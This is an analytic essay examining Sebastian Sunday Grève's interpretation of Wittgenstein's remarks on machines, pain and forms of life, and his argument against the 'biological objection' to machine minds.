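# Sebastian Sunday Grève on whether Wittgenstein thought machines could think

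## What Wittgenstein wrote about machines and thinking, and why Grève took it up

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) was an Austrian-born philosopher who taught at Cambridge and, in his later career, wrote mostly about how words have meaning. He wrote only a handful of short remarks about thinking machines. Some date from the early 1930s, before electronic computers existed, and others come from *Philosophical Investigations*, which his editors published in 1953. Philosophers still disagree about whether these remarks allow for the possibility of a machine that thinks. Sebastian Sunday Grève, a philosopher at Peking University, holds that they do. He also uses them in his own argument that a machine could have the kind of mind a human being has.

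Much of the dispute concerns one sentence in section 281 of the *Investigations*. An imagined objector asks whether Wittgenstein's view implies that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. Wittgenstein answers that we can say only of "a living human being" and "what resembles (behaves like) a living human ..." that it sees, is deaf or is conscious.

Readers can take this sentence in two ways. On the exclusion reading, only living people and creatures close to them can be said to see or be conscious. A computer is neither, so "the computer is conscious" is a misuse of words, which is worse than a false statement, and "a machine thinks" stays senseless whatever machines come to do. On the open reading, which is Sunday Grève's, the sentence states a condition that a machine might one day meet by being enough like a human being. He also makes a further argument about machine minds, and someone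 could accept either the reading or the argument and reject the other.

### What a grammatical remark is

On either reading, Wittgenstein was making a remark about grammar, a word he used more broadly than usual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* describes grammar in his sense as a wide network of rules that determine which moves in language make sense.

One of his examples in the *Philosophical Investigations* is "One plays patience by oneself" (patience is the card game Americans call solitaire). The sentence explains what counts as patience, though it looks like a report on the habits of card players. Nobody established it by watching them, and finding two people playing cards against each other wouldn't refute it, because we would say they were playing some other game. Wittgenstein compares the sentence with "Sensations are private", which many philosophers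 have taken for a deep truth about the mind.

He also offers a kind of test, trying to picture the opposite of a sentence. We can do this with "This table has the same length as the one over there" by picturing two tables of different lengths. With "Every rod has a length", there is nothing to picture except a rod. This second sentence misleads us because it has the form of an empirical claim. It is a grammatical remark, a statement about how we meaningfully use a word, here "length", rather than about something people discovered by observation.

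The difference is especially easy to miss when the word "can't" is used. In the Blue Book, a set of notes from 1933–34, Wittgenstein contrasts two sentences. The first is that three men can't sit side by side on a bench a yard long. This is a physical impossibility, and thinner men might fit. The second is that three times eighteen inches won't go into three feet. This is a rule about measures, so it holds whatever size the men are.

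Wittgenstein's own examples suggest that what grammar excludes is not always excluded for good. One example is feeling toothache in another man's tooth, which sounds absurd. He describes someone who has the sensation of toothache, reaches for the sore place, has the feelings in his fingers that go with touching the painful tooth, and sees his hand resting on a tooth in somebody else's mouth. Wittgenstein says that he would without doubt call this toothache in another person's tooth. Similarly, he says that "unconscious pain" has a sense once we fix what would show that a man has a pain he doesn't know of. So a form of words that has no use today may acquire one when the circumstances change, or when people agree on what would count. Wittgenstein does not apply this point to machines in these passages, but it is important for understanding his remarks on them.

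### The two passages in the Blue Book

Liu (2021), in *Wittgenstein in the Machine*, recounts how the notes came about. Wittgenstein had announced a Cambridge course called "Philosophy for Mathematicians". Thirty or forty people turned up, which distressed him, and after a few weeks he told them he could not go on lecturing. Instead, he dictated the notes to a small group of students, and the blue paper covers of the copies gave the book its name. One of the group, Margaret Masterman, later founded a research unit in Cambridge that was among the first to attempt translation by computer. Liu observes that Wittgenstein himself does not seem to have thought much about machine intelligence.

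Wittgenstein comes to machines through the claim that thinking consists essentially in operating with signs. If it does, we can call thinking an activity of the writing hand or the larynx, provided we understand what such statements amount to. An objector will protest that thinking is an event in private consciousness and nothing material. Wittgenstein takes the question "Could a machine think?" to express this protest. He postpones that question and offers a parallel one for the moment: "Can a machine have toothache?" He predicts that his listeners will be inclined to say that it can't. "The impossibility of which you speak is a logical one," he tells them, so they can't just mean that no machine has had toothache so far. He then comments briefly on how a thought or a toothache relates to whoever has it, and drops the subject.

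Wittgenstein asserts here that people who say a machine can't have toothache are making a logical point, not summing up observations. He reports the denial as something they are inclined to say, without asserting it himself. But he does not correct them either, and a defender of the exclusion reading can fairly ask why not, if he thought they were wrong.

Another passage in the Blue Book helps to explain why the impossibility would be logical. Wittgenstein says we learn the phrase "so-and-so has toothache" when others point out how people with toothache behave, for instance that they hold their cheeks. Such behaviour is a criterion, which means it is part of the phrase's meaning. A red patch on the cheek, which experience might show to accompany toothache, would be only a symptom. Nobody teaches us how a machine with toothache behaves. If there is nothing we would count as a machine's having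 toothache, then the sentence "a machine has toothache" has no use, and inspecting machines will not change that. Wittgenstein does not connect the two discussions himself, but if they belong together, the impossibility depends both on what machines are like and on what we are prepared to count as a machine's having toothache.

Wittgenstein returns to the postponed question later in the notes, while discussing the theory that mental phenomena emerge once an animal's body has become complex enough. He sees some obvious truth in this, since people talk and write and an amoeba doesn't, but says it raises the problem of whether a machine could think. (He uses "machine" very broadly, allowing that its behaviour might follow the laws of physics or, possibly, laws of another kind that apply to organisms.) The trouble with "A machine thinks" is that the sentence "seems somehow nonsensical", as though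 someone had asked what colour the number 3 is. The trouble is not that we haven't yet found a machine that can do it. That would make it like the question of whether a machine can liquefy a gas, which someone might have asked a hundred years earlier and which engineers could answer by building one.

Wittgenstein states the contrast with liquefying a gas flatly, but he hedges "nonsensical" twice, with "seems" and "somehow", and immediately explains where the impression comes from. Looked at in one way, personal experience appears to be the basis of everything we say about physical processes, so it sounds absurd to call it their product. But looking at things this way also inclines us towards a misleading picture in which the whole world consists of a single material. He compares the resulting unease to the effect of a popular scientist announcing that floors aren't really solid because they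 are mostly empty space, and comments, "We are up against trouble caused by our way of expression." The impression of nonsense therefore comes in the middle of a diagnosis of confusions, and anyone who quotes the line as a verdict has to leave out the hedges. However, Wittgenstein never calls the impression mistaken, and he gives no hint of what would dispel it.

Liu reads the toothache question as a parody of the question about thinking. On her account, Wittgenstein found the sentence "Could a machine think?" flawed and wanted its sense examined before anyone argued over whether machines can think. He certainly asks for the sense to be examined first, but his phrase "seems somehow nonsensical" is too tentative to show that he had already judged the sentence flawed.

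### The objection that machines are not alive

Sunday Grève came to these questions from Wittgenstein scholarship. According to his Peking University faculty page, *Sebastian Sunday Grève*, he spent his last undergraduate year at the Wittgenstein Archives in Bergen, took his doctorate at Oxford in 2018, joined Peking University in 2019, and has had tenure there since 2026. His publications listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, include several papers on Wittgenstein and one on Alan Turing's philosophy of AI.

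In his main text on thinking machines, the article *Artificial Forms of Life*, Sunday Grève (2023) sets out to answer what he calls the biological objection: human mindedness requires being alive, and machines are not alive, so machines cannot have human mindedness. By human mindedness he means being intelligent, conscious, sentient and so on in the way typical of a human being. He thinks this may be the only important objection that Turing overlooked in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", his 1950 essay on whether machines can think. Turing did answer people who said that machines are not conscious, but someone could allow that a robot might have consciousness of a sort and still insist that, since it isn't alive, its consciousness must differ essentially from ours. Sunday Grève sees this as the last resort of people who would not accept that a machine was intelligent even if it performed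 as well as any human.

Grève uses "machine" as Turing did, to mean a digital computer, but adds the requirement that it consist mainly of non-living materials such as silicon or plastic. This makes his task harder, because he cannot make his case by pointing to an organism grown in a laboratory or by saying that the human body is a machine too. His sense of "machine" is also much narrower than the one in the Blue Book, where a machine might have obeyed the laws of living things.

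Grève does not attack either premise directly. He points out that even biologists have no agreed definition of life, and he wants an argument that works however life is defined. He argues that machines can probably supply whatever human mindedness requires, so if it requires life, machines can probably be alive. His other reason for not engaging directly is less persuasive. He thinks the objection appeals to people today because of ignorance and a bias towards their own kind, which he calls "bioism" and ranks with racism and speciesism. He concedes that a belief that comes from bias may still be true. Some people who hold this one have also given reasons for it.

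One of them is Thomas Fuchs, a German psychiatrist and philosopher, whom Sunday Grève credits with the most general and explicit statement of the objection so far. Sunday Grève quotes him as saying that the primary function of consciousness is to keep an organism alive by keeping its internal state in balance. Hunger, thirst, pain and pleasure serve this function. They give rise to a bodily sense of being alive, on which all the higher mental functions rest. On this view, there is no consciousness without life, and no thinking without consciousness. Fuchs adds that machines can never be alive because they are not autopoietic, meaning that they do not continually produce and maintain themselves. Sunday Grève replies that a silicon robot would not obviously fail some definitions of this kind, and he notes that the biologists who introduced the idea spoke of an "autopoietic machine".

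Fuchs writes that crediting a robot with understanding language is as nonsensical as crediting a clock with knowledge of time. This is a claim about what it makes sense to say, and he does not present it as a finding about robots that someone might overturn. Wittgenstein was examining the same sort of claim when he asked about toothache. Sunday Grève notices this similarity, and it is one reason Wittgenstein's method matters to him.

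The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is a less clear case. His *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) was for decades among the best-known attacks on artificial intelligence, and Liu notes that he drew on Wittgenstein to support it. In a passage Sunday Grève quotes, Dreyfus says that AI would take "nothing short of a formalization of the human form of life", and that this form of life cannot be programmed. Dreyfus doubts here that human life can be written down as explicit rules, which is a separate question from whether the thing running the rules is alive. A machine that acquired its abilities in some other way might escape his objection. Sunday Grève says only that it is "at least arguable" that Dreyfus was tacitly relying on the biological objection.

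Sunday Grève makes a bolder claim about John Searle. He argues that the biological objection is hidden behind Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters but understands no Chinese. As evidence, he quotes a passage where Searle attributes his own understanding to his being an organism with a certain biological structure. But Searle goes on to say that a different chemistry might also produce a mind, and that this is an empirical question. The quoted passage does not say that only a living thing could have a mind.

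Dreyfus and Fuchs both use Wittgenstein's phrase "form of life" (*Lebensform*), which means roughly the shared activity in which words have their place. Wittgenstein says in the *Investigations* that speaking a language is part of a form of life. For Fuchs, sharing a form of life is the basic condition for understanding anyone, and robots "do not belong to this shared form of life" because they have no living body, and hence no felt one. Sunday Grève agrees with Fuchs and Dreyfus, and believes Wittgenstein would have agreed, that having a human mind depends on sharing the human form of life, so if only living things can share it, he has conceded the argument to Fuchs.

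Sunday Grève therefore needs to show that, for Wittgenstein, a thing without life could share a form of life. He looks for evidence in the *Investigations* and does not cite the Blue Book. He begins with the point that Wittgenstein, unlike Dreyfus and Fuchs, never concluded that machines could not have human minds, and so seems not to have held both premises of the biological objection. Since Wittgenstein agreed that the form of life is important, Sunday Grève infers that on his account a thing can share the human form of life without being alive. This inference is weak, because Wittgenstein may never have considered the two premises together, or may have left open whether machines could be alive. The claim needs support from what Wittgenstein wrote about stones, flies, dolls and corpses in the sections around 281, and about machines in sections 359 and 360.

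## How Grève reads the remarks in the Philosophical Investigations

Sunday Grève begins with section 281, where Wittgenstein says that we can call something conscious, or deaf, only if it is a living human being or resembles (behaves like) one. Sunday Grève points out that this does not imply that whatever has sensations must be alive, because a thing can resemble a living human being without being human or alive.

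This is logically right, but it leaves open whether being alive is one of the ways in which the thing has to resemble us. Similarly, if a shopkeeper accepts only gold coins "and what resembles them", we still don't know whether a gilt coin resembles them in the right way.

The words Wittgenstein puts in brackets partly answer this. The German in *Philosophische Untersuchungen* is "was ihm ähnlich ist, (sich ähnlich benimmt)", literally "what is similar to him, (behaves similarly)". In the brackets, he explains the similarity as one of behaviour. Two sections later, in section 283, he repeats the condition for pain without the word "living", writing that we can say "only of what behaves like a human being" that it has pains. Sunday Grève does not cite this sentence, though it supports his reading better than the one he does cite. A defender of the exclusion reading can reply that Wittgenstein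 had just used the word "living" and saw no need to repeat it.

Wittgenstein lists opposites together among the things we can say of what resembles us: it sees, or is blind; it hears, or is deaf. A stone doesn't see, but it isn't blind either. So we could sensibly call a machine that met the condition sighted or blind, and it might turn out to be blind. Jônadas Techio, in *Seeing Souls*, accordingly counts the sentence among Wittgenstein's claims about the grammar of psychological predicates and the conditions for ascribing them to others.

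Fuchs, the psychiatrist who defends the biological objection, also asks for expressions of feeling "sufficiently similar to ours". But he adds that whatever has them must be a living being, either of our species or descended from another. Section 281 contains no requirement this explicit.

### Human chauvinism

Anyone who takes the living human being as the standard invites complaints of anthropocentrism (defining psychological words purely by the human case) and anthropomorphism (extending them uncritically to things that aren't human). Sunday Grève suspects that nobody can avoid being accused of one or the other.

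Grève answers with a remark by the American philosopher John Haugeland, from the 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. Haugeland wrote that "human chauvinism" is built into our concept of intelligence. He thought we have no other concept, and that if we escaped the prejudice "we wouldn't know what we were talking about". But he also thought the concept could apply "to all manner of creatures", not only humans.

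Sunday Grève extends this to all our everyday psychological concepts. Human beings are our examples of what the words mean, and we then apply the words to anything enough like a human being. We already apply them to animals, and hardly anyone denies that a dog can see. Similarly, the foot was once the length of a man's foot, but people use it to measure tables.

This refutes the argument that machines can't think because they aren't human, but not the argument that they can't think because they aren't alive, since a standard taken from human beings is also taken from living things. As Sunday Grève notes, Fuchs would insist on "living creatures" where Haugeland wrote "creatures". Familiar examples such as dogs and cats don't help to decide between the two wordings, because these animals are alive too.

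### Machines, chairs and stoves

In section 359 Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think, and whether it could be in pain. He responds by asking whether we should call the human body such a machine, and says it surely comes as close as possible to being one. In section 360 an imagined speaker objects that a machine surely cannot think. Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement. He says that people say "only of a human being and what is like one" that it thinks, though they also say it of dolls and perhaps of ghosts.

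Sunday Grève concludes that, in Wittgenstein's view, people can meaningfully say that a machine thinks, and may even be right. He is slightly more cautious about pain, where he adds "probably".

The text does not quite give him this. When Wittgenstein denies that the protest is empirical, he does not say that it is wrong. "One plays patience by oneself" isn't empirical either, and it is perfectly correct. A defender of the exclusion reading can take the rest of section 360 as explaining why the protest is correct: we speak of thinking only in human beings and things like them, and machines are not like them. To reach his conclusion, Sunday Grève needs the further premise that a machine could be like a human being. Wittgenstein comes nearest to it when he says how close the human body is to being such a machine, and even this may mean that nothing else comes as close. (Sunday Grève admits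 that the voices in these dialogues can be hard to tell apart, and says he has no space to argue about them.)

A better argument for the open reading of section 360 is that Wittgenstein answers the protest by stating a condition, and this time he leaves out the word "living". The machines of his day plainly failed the condition, but whether every machine must fail it depends on what machines come to be like.

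Sunday Grève also concludes that what we mean by saying that a machine thinks depends on how much the machine is like a human being. Section 361 supports this well. It opens with the sentence "The chair is thinking to itself", and Wittgenstein asks where the chair does this, whether in one of its parts or in the air around it, and how its silent talk differs from that of the chair next to it. We don't ask where a man talks to himself. Wittgenstein explains that the question seems to need an answer for the chair because we want to know in what way the chair is like a human being, for instance whether its head is at the top of the back. We don't know what the sentence about the chair means until someone tells us what the likeness is.

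A few sections earlier, Wittgenstein argues that we can't explain "the stove is in pain" just by saying that the stove has the same thing I have when I am in pain. He compares this with explaining "It's 5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here at 5 o'clock. That explanation fails because we don't know in what cases to call the two times the same. In the same way, adding "just as I am" gives no sense to "this machine is in pain". Somebody would have to give a criterion for saying this of a machine, and the natural candidate is what the machine does.

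It is less clear how much likeness would be enough. Oswald Hanfling, in *Machines as Persons?* (1991), warned against treating thinking as one particular activity, as if "Can machines think?" were like "Can machines make a noise?". He held that we can't consider thinking apart from the feelings, attitudes and moral relationships that belong to being a person. On that view, a machine that only did sums would resemble us too narrowly to count as thinking.

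Finally, Sunday Grève concludes from these sections that it is useful to ask why we don't normally regard the human body as a machine. One obvious answer is that the body is alive. He thinks, based on sections 357 and 284, that Wittgenstein considered this answer and rejected it.

### Dolls and secondary uses

Section 282 seems to weaken the support that the dolls and ghosts of section 360 give the open reading. Wittgenstein says in section 360 that we speak of both as thinking, though neither is alive. In section 282 he discusses what we say when we play with dolls, and he calls this use of the concept of pain "a secondary one". He asks us to imagine people who ascribed pain only to inanimate things and pitied only dolls. He compares this case with that of children playing trains, whose game is connected with what they know about trains. Children of a tribe that had never come across trains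 could learn the game from others and play it without knowing that it imitated anything, but it would not make the same kind of sense to them as to us. Pity for dolls seems to depend on pity for people in a similar way.

With this distinction, a defender of the exclusion reading can grant that we talk meaningfully of machines thinking, but only in the way we talk of a doll's headache. Peter Hacker allows for such a view in *Men, minds and machines* (1990). He says that many expressions apply "literally or primarily" only to human beings and to creatures that behave like them, and he puts "calculate" in quotation marks when he writes about computers. Wittgenstein's own phrase, "what resembles" a human being, is wider and does not mention creatures. The largest gap in Sunday Grève's reading is that he quotes the sentence about dolls from section 360 but does not discuss section 282.

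His best reply is that the doll's pain is secondary because the doll does nothing. The child decides when it hurts, does the crying for it, and ends the pain when the game is over. A machine that cried out, protected its injured arm and complained about it the next morning would not depend on anyone's game. By the test in section 283, it would belong with the primary cases. Section 282 opens with an objector who says that in a fairy tale even a pot can see and hear. Wittgenstein answers, "Certainly; but it can also talk," which means that the pot, too, behaves like a human being.

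Part of this reply comes from Christopher Cherry, whose paper *Machines as Persons?* (1991) Hanfling was answering. Cherry observes that Wittgenstein tended to take inert dolls as his model of things that don't feel, and assumed that a machine's behaviour must look mechanical. Cherry sees no logical absurdity in people building machines with more lifelike features. He quotes a remark in which Wittgenstein gives behaviour more weight than shape, saying that a dog is more like a human being than something with a human form that "behaved mechanically".

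Cherry's observation also creates a difficulty for Sunday Grève, who relies partly on the fact that Wittgenstein "never concluded" that machines could not have human minds. If Wittgenstein never pictured a machine whose behaviour wasn't mechanical, we can learn little from his silence about such machines. The argument still has some support, which Sunday Grève does not mention. In section 360 Wittgenstein wrote down the flat denial that machines can think, but did not simply agree with it. He was capable of flat denials, as in section 344, where he says that we speak of someone's talking to himself only if that person can talk in the ordinary sense, and that we do not say it of a parrot or a gramophone. His failure to deny as flatly that machines can think is therefore evidence, though slight, that he held the opposite view.

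### Talking to oneself

In section 357, Wittgenstein notes that we do not say that possibly a dog talks to itself, and asks whether this is because we know its mind in such detail. One might say, he suggests, that if one sees the behaviour of a living being, one sees its mind. When he says that he is talking to himself, he does not say it on the basis of observing his own behaviour, but "it makes sense only because I do behave in this way".

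Sunday Grève takes the opening question to show that Wittgenstein is again making a conceptual point, not reporting on particular dogs. He also draws attention to the first person. When I say that I am talking to myself, I don't consult my behaviour, yet my words would make no sense if I didn't behave as I do. This matters for his reading because one's own case is where something inner, independent of behaviour, would seem most likely to give the words their meaning. In the next lines, an objector suggests that the sentence surely makes sense because I mean it. Wittgenstein calls this idea "as it were, a dream of our language".

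The phrase "living being" is awkward for Sunday Grève's reading. He takes the sentence to be a possible answer that Wittgenstein raises and then moves past, but Wittgenstein could move past an answer without rejecting it. It helps Sunday Grève more that the German word is *Lebewesen*, an ordinary word for a creature of any kind and a natural choice when the example is a dog. The word need not put any special stress on life.

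The parrot and the gramophone give Grève better evidence. Wittgenstein mentions them together as failing the same condition, even though the parrot is alive and the gramophone isn't. So being alive is not enough for talking to oneself, but Wittgenstein doesn't say whether something without life could ever do it.

### The stone, the fly and the corpse

The argument that life is not a separate requirement rests mostly on section 284. Sunday Grève introduces it as a continuation of the remark about the dog, although it comes 73 sections before that remark. Wittgenstein asks us to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, and says we might as well ascribe them to a number. Then he asks us to look at a wriggling fly, and at once pain "seems able to get a foothold". A corpse, he says, seems quite inaccessible to pain. He adds that we have different attitudes to the living and the dead,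 and that all our reactions to them differ. He imagines someone objecting that this can't simply be because living beings move in certain ways and dead ones don't, and he suggests in reply that this is a case of the transition "from quantity to quality".

The phrase comes from Hegel, and Marxists later took it up. Sunday Grève cites a commentary by Hacker, who explains it as an abrupt change in quality caused by a marginal change in quantity. A stock example is water that boils when it becomes one degree hotter. On Sunday Grève's reading, the objector thinks that we may ascribe pain to something only if it shows enough lifelike behaviour and also has some independent quality, such as being alive. Wittgenstein rejects the requirement of an independent quality. Once something shows enough lifelike behaviour, the change in quality has already happened, and we may correctly ascribe mental capacities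 to it.

An anonymous reviewer pressed him on this point, and he gives further support in a note. Part of this support is a manuscript remark about music, in which Wittgenstein says that a theme changes its character when someone plays it at very different tempi, and calls this a transition from quantity to quality. Only the speed differs, so the new character is not a further ingredient added to the notes. The remark is good evidence of how Wittgenstein used the phrase.

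In the note, Sunday Grève also appeals to sections 285 and 286. Section 286 opens with the objection that it is absurd to say of a body that it has pain. Sunday Grève takes this to show what sort of point Wittgenstein thought he had just made in section 284. But Wittgenstein had said at the end of section 283 that one has to say of a body that it has pains, and the objection may be a reply to that. Section 285 is more useful to Sunday Grève, though he does not explain how. Wittgenstein says there that we can describe a facial expression without giving the measurements of the face. A slight movement at the corners of the mouth can turn a sad face into a friendly one, and nothing else has to be added.

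The other examples can't show whether life is a separate requirement, because the fly is alive and moves, while the stone and the corpse are neither alive nor moving. To separate the two conditions, we would need a living thing that doesn't behave as animals do and a lifeless thing that behaves like a living one. Plants are an example of the first, and Wittgenstein says in section 283 that he does not transfer his idea of pain to stones or plants. The only example of the second in these sections is the pot in the fairy tale.

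Someone who thinks life is required should rely on the sentence about our attitudes, which Sunday Grève quotes but does not discuss. In it, Wittgenstein contrasts our attitude to the living with our attitude to the dead, and he describes such attitudes in the sections that follow. When a man's hand hurts, we comfort the man, not the hand, and we look into his eyes. Pity is "one form of being convinced that someone else is in pain". If attitudes like these are part of ascribing pain, and we have them only towards living things, then we could not ascribe pain to a machine even if it winced.

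The best reply comes from another remark of Wittgenstein's, "the attitude comes before the opinion," which Simo Säätelä quotes in *Human Beings and Automatons*. Wittgenstein says there that he could have learned in school physiology to call a human being an automaton, and it would not have influenced his attitude towards anyone. Similarly, we don't establish that the fly is alive before we respond to its wriggling. If people don't need a biological finding to take this attitude, they might take it towards a machine that moved and looked as we do. Säätelä is discussing human beings and does not extend the point to machines. Säätelä takes our attitude towards human beings to imply that calling another person an automaton makes no sense.

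Section 284 can also be read to mean that life is itself the new quality. On this reading, enough movement of the right kind amounts to being alive, with nothing further hidden behind it. Sunday Grève also holds that life is not an extra ingredient. But a machine that passed the threshold would then count as alive, so the passage would not support his claim that, for Wittgenstein, something can share the human form of life without being alive. He heads his discussion "Wittgenstein's Rejection of the Biological Objection", but section 284 cannot establish that Wittgenstein rejected it.

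Sunday Grève also does not think that lifelike behaviour is enough by itself. He points out that if it were, a string puppet would have mental capacities whenever someone played it well enough. He therefore adds that the thing must share a form of life. If sharing a form of life were a quality beyond behaviour, he would be making the same move as the objector in section 284, so he has to explain it as behaviour too, over a longer time and in a wider setting than a puppet show.

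## From reading to argument: how a machine could share the human form of life

To rule out the string puppet, Sunday Grève relies on Wittgenstein's notion of a form of life, which he explains by starting with the word "form". In his early work, Wittgenstein looked for logical forms, the structures hidden under the grammar of ordinary sentences, and wanted to write them in symbols. Sunday Grève thinks that forms of life took their place in the 1930s. We specify a form of life by describing how people live, or how imaginary people might. Sunday Grève thinks forms of life are typically both biological and social, whereas commentators have mostly argued about which of the two they are. He also thinks few of them have noticed how abstract a "form" is. Objectively, he says, a form of life is "nothing but a pattern of activity". We abstract it from the lives of living beings, but he sees no reason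 why something lifeless couldn't share it.

Wittgenstein's remarks on grief support Sunday Grève. Wittgenstein writes that "grief" describes a pattern that recurs with variations in the tapestry of life. If a man's expressions of sorrow and joy alternated with the ticking of a clock, they would not form the characteristic pattern of either.

However, the abstractness of forms shows less than Sunday Grève suggests. Wittgenstein counts eating and drinking as part of our natural history, along with giving orders and having a chat. A silicon robot could presumably give orders, but whether it could eat, rather than just take in food, depends on what happens to the food. Some parts of the human pattern might need a living body, even if the pattern is an abstract form.

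### The vase, the dog and the hope of being paid

A man might point at a blue vase, first to show us its colour and then its shape, and he may move his finger the same way both times. He will say that he meant something different each time, or concentrated his attention differently, and in section 33 Wittgenstein asks how he does that. People sometimes trace an outline or cover it with a hand, but they don't do the same thing in every case. Because we can't name a bodily action that makes the difference, we suppose that a mental one does. Wittgenstein replies that even if something did recur every time, "it would still depend on the circumstances" whether the man had pointed at the shape. If he goes on to order the same vase in red, he was probably pointing at the shape.

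Sunday Grève describes pointing at the shape as a form of life. Wittgenstein writes in section 23 that speaking is part of an activity, "or of a form of life". Sunday Grève's looser usage allows the phrase to cover both a single gesture and the whole of human life.

In section 250 Wittgenstein asks why a dog can't simulate pain, and whether it is too honest. We might train a dog to howl as if it were in pain when it isn't, but "the right surroundings" for real simulation would still be missing. A child who fakes a stomach ache wants to stay at home, has seen other people ill, and knows what will happen if his mother finds out. The dog's howl might sound perfect and still have none of this around it. (Sunday Grève thinks a dog could learn something that deserved the name "dog simulation of pain", and that Wittgenstein was wrong if he meant to deny it.)

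Hope works the same way. Wittgenstein asks in section 583 whether someone could feel ardent hope for one second, no matter what came before or after. In section 584 he imagines sitting in his room and hoping that N.N. will bring him some money. If we cut one minute out of this and put it in other surroundings, where perhaps nobody has money, what happens in that minute is no longer hoping.

Sunday Grève does not return to the puppet, but these examples suggest how he would deal with it. Nothing injured the puppet this morning, and it won't avoid the stove tomorrow. The wider pattern is that of a person pulling strings to put on a show.

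### Why no animal shares any part of it

Sunday Grève concludes that no known animal shares any part of the human form of life, not even seeing, eating or walking. He reasons that each human capacity is a pattern of activity whose nature depends on its place in human life as a whole. Since language runs through all of human life, a creature that doesn't speak can have only something similar to these capacities.

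On this view, a dog's fear is a different state from human fear, "dog fear", rather than human fear with something missing. We use the same word because the dog's behaviour resembles ours. Sunday Grève calls two beings likeminded if their mental states are mostly the same in quality, and he holds that humans and animals are not likeminded at all. He hopes this will satisfy opponents who want human beings to be exceptional.

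Sunday Grève says he has tried only to make the view plausible, and it has difficulties. A medieval monk and a present-day teenager live very different lives. If every part depends on the whole, we need to know why the monk's hunger is the same in quality as the teenager's when a chimpanzee's is not. The fact that both speak might seem to explain this, but infants and some disabled people don't speak. Sunday Grève says that they show imperfect versions of human patterns, whereas animals don't. An infant will usually grow into the full pattern, but some people never will. The most obvious explanation of why their activity still counts as human is that they had human parents, which would make biology part of the human form of life after all.

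### The alternative history

His argument about machines also relies on how children learn words for sensations. Wittgenstein suggests in section 244 that a child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and then sentences to use in place of crying. Sunday Grève infers that "pain" refers to something other people can in principle recognise, and that speakers of a language take one another to be likeminded. He then argues as follows:

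1. Imagine that humans and humanoid robots have always lived together in roughly equal numbers, and that nobody notices a difference for thousands of years. The robots have near-perfect simulations of circulation, digestion and reproduction. The two groups mix at every level of society, and nobody has ever seen a brain.
2. In that society, words such as "human", "intelligent", "sentient" and "alive" have always covered both groups. When people discover that some of them are silicon inside, neither group has a good reason to say that the other was never really intelligent or sentient. The words developed to pick out what both groups share.
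3. Humans and robots in this society share a single form of life, so they are likeminded.
4. Our own psychological concepts developed among people who knew next to nothing about brains. In this respect they have the same history as the concepts in the imagined society, and we can treat the two sets as identical.
5. Our concepts therefore apply to such robots too, and a machine can have human mindedness.

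This reasoning seems to work just as well for "alive", a word people used for thousands of years without knowing about cells. If so, the robots are alive in the everyday sense, and Sunday Grève has an argument against the claim that machines are not alive, although he says he is neutral about it. He could reply that biologists have since changed what we mean by "alive", but then an opponent could say that neuroscientists have done the same for "conscious".

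He also suggests that the robots' bodies might be the same as ours except for the central nervous system. This makes the story easier to believe, but it conflicts with his requirement that a machine consist mainly of non-living materials, because a flesh-and-blood body with a silicon brain would be mostly living tissue.

### Searle's dummy and the friend full of wires

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle attacked the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has cognitive states. He allowed that we would naturally credit a robot with a mind if it behaved as we do. We do the same with animals, because they behave coherently and we can see that they consist of "similar stuff to ourselves". But he thought that if we opened the robot's head and found no brain, we would conclude that it was just "an ingenious mechanical dummy". A follower of Searle would say that the humans in the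 alternative history have lived with an illusion for so long that their concepts prevent them from questioning it.

Sunday Grève agrees that many people would react as Searle describes, and blames their bias towards their own kind. He offers his own story, in which your best friend's head pops open during dinner and there are only wires inside. Your friend stays calm and begins to explain. Sunday Grève expects that you wouldn't infer that your friend had never been conscious. He adds that most of us have no direct evidence that we, or the people we know best, have brains. If it turned out that nobody had one, neuroscientists would have a great deal to rethink, but the rest of us would go on using words like "angry" and "scared" as before.

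For support he quotes section 420, where Wittgenstein asks whether he can't imagine that the people around him are automata that lack consciousness but behave as usual. Wittgenstein tells us to try saying to ourselves, in the street, that the children over there are mere automata. Either the words will become "quite empty" or we will give ourselves some kind of uncanny feeling.

Sunday Grève says that Wittgenstein got "this kind of case exactly right", but section 420 describes a different case. In it, Wittgenstein describes an attempt to see ordinary children as automata, and compares it with seeing the cross-pieces of a window as a swastika. He does not say what we should think if someone opened a child's head and found wires. A defender of the exclusion reading could also point out that he uses "automata" here for things that lack consciousness.

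The dinner story is convincing as a prediction of how we would treat a friend, but it is harder to say whether we would be right. Suppose that the wires lead to a radio receiver, and that a stranger in another city has been controlling the body for years. Everything we had observed of our friend would be the same, but we would now think that the body was a puppet with no mind of its own. We could have found this out only by looking inside or by finding the stranger.

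Sunday Grève can accept this. He claims that if we can't tell robots from humans without opening their heads, and all other observable patterns are the same, we have "every reason to believe" that they are likeminded. Later discoveries can override such reasons. But he would need to explain why finding a receiver should change our minds when finding a silicon processor should not. He might say that only the receiver shows that the activity is somebody else's.

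### Could "pain" work like "water"?

The weakest step in the argument is from shared ignorance to shared concepts. In the 1970s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined another planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He held that this liquid is not water, and wasn't water even when nobody on either planet could have told the difference. The two populations were equally ignorant, but their word "water" referred to different things because they had learned it from samples of different liquids.

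If "pain" works like this, it picks out some inner condition shared by our samples, which have all been living creatures with nervous systems. In the alternative history, the samples included robots from the start. So the word people use there might apply to robots while ours didn't, even though speakers in both histories knew nothing about the brain when the words developed.

Sunday Grève considers a similar objection. He grants that our psychological concepts have probably only ever referred to beings with brains, at least in their primary use, but replies that this would not stop us from applying them to beings we hadn't known about. This reply works for a word like "swim", which we could apply to a new animal whatever it had inside, but not for "water", which we don't apply to a liquid with the wrong chemical composition.

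The example of the vase gives him a better reply, and he says in a note that his argument follows similar lines. Even if the same inner process occurred whenever anyone pointed at a shape, we would still judge from the circumstances whether someone was pointing at the shape. "Pointing at the shape" therefore doesn't work like "water", and "hope" doesn't seem to either. If a woman waits up all evening for her son and keeps going to the window, it is hard to see what discovery about her neurons could show that she wasn't hoping he would come.

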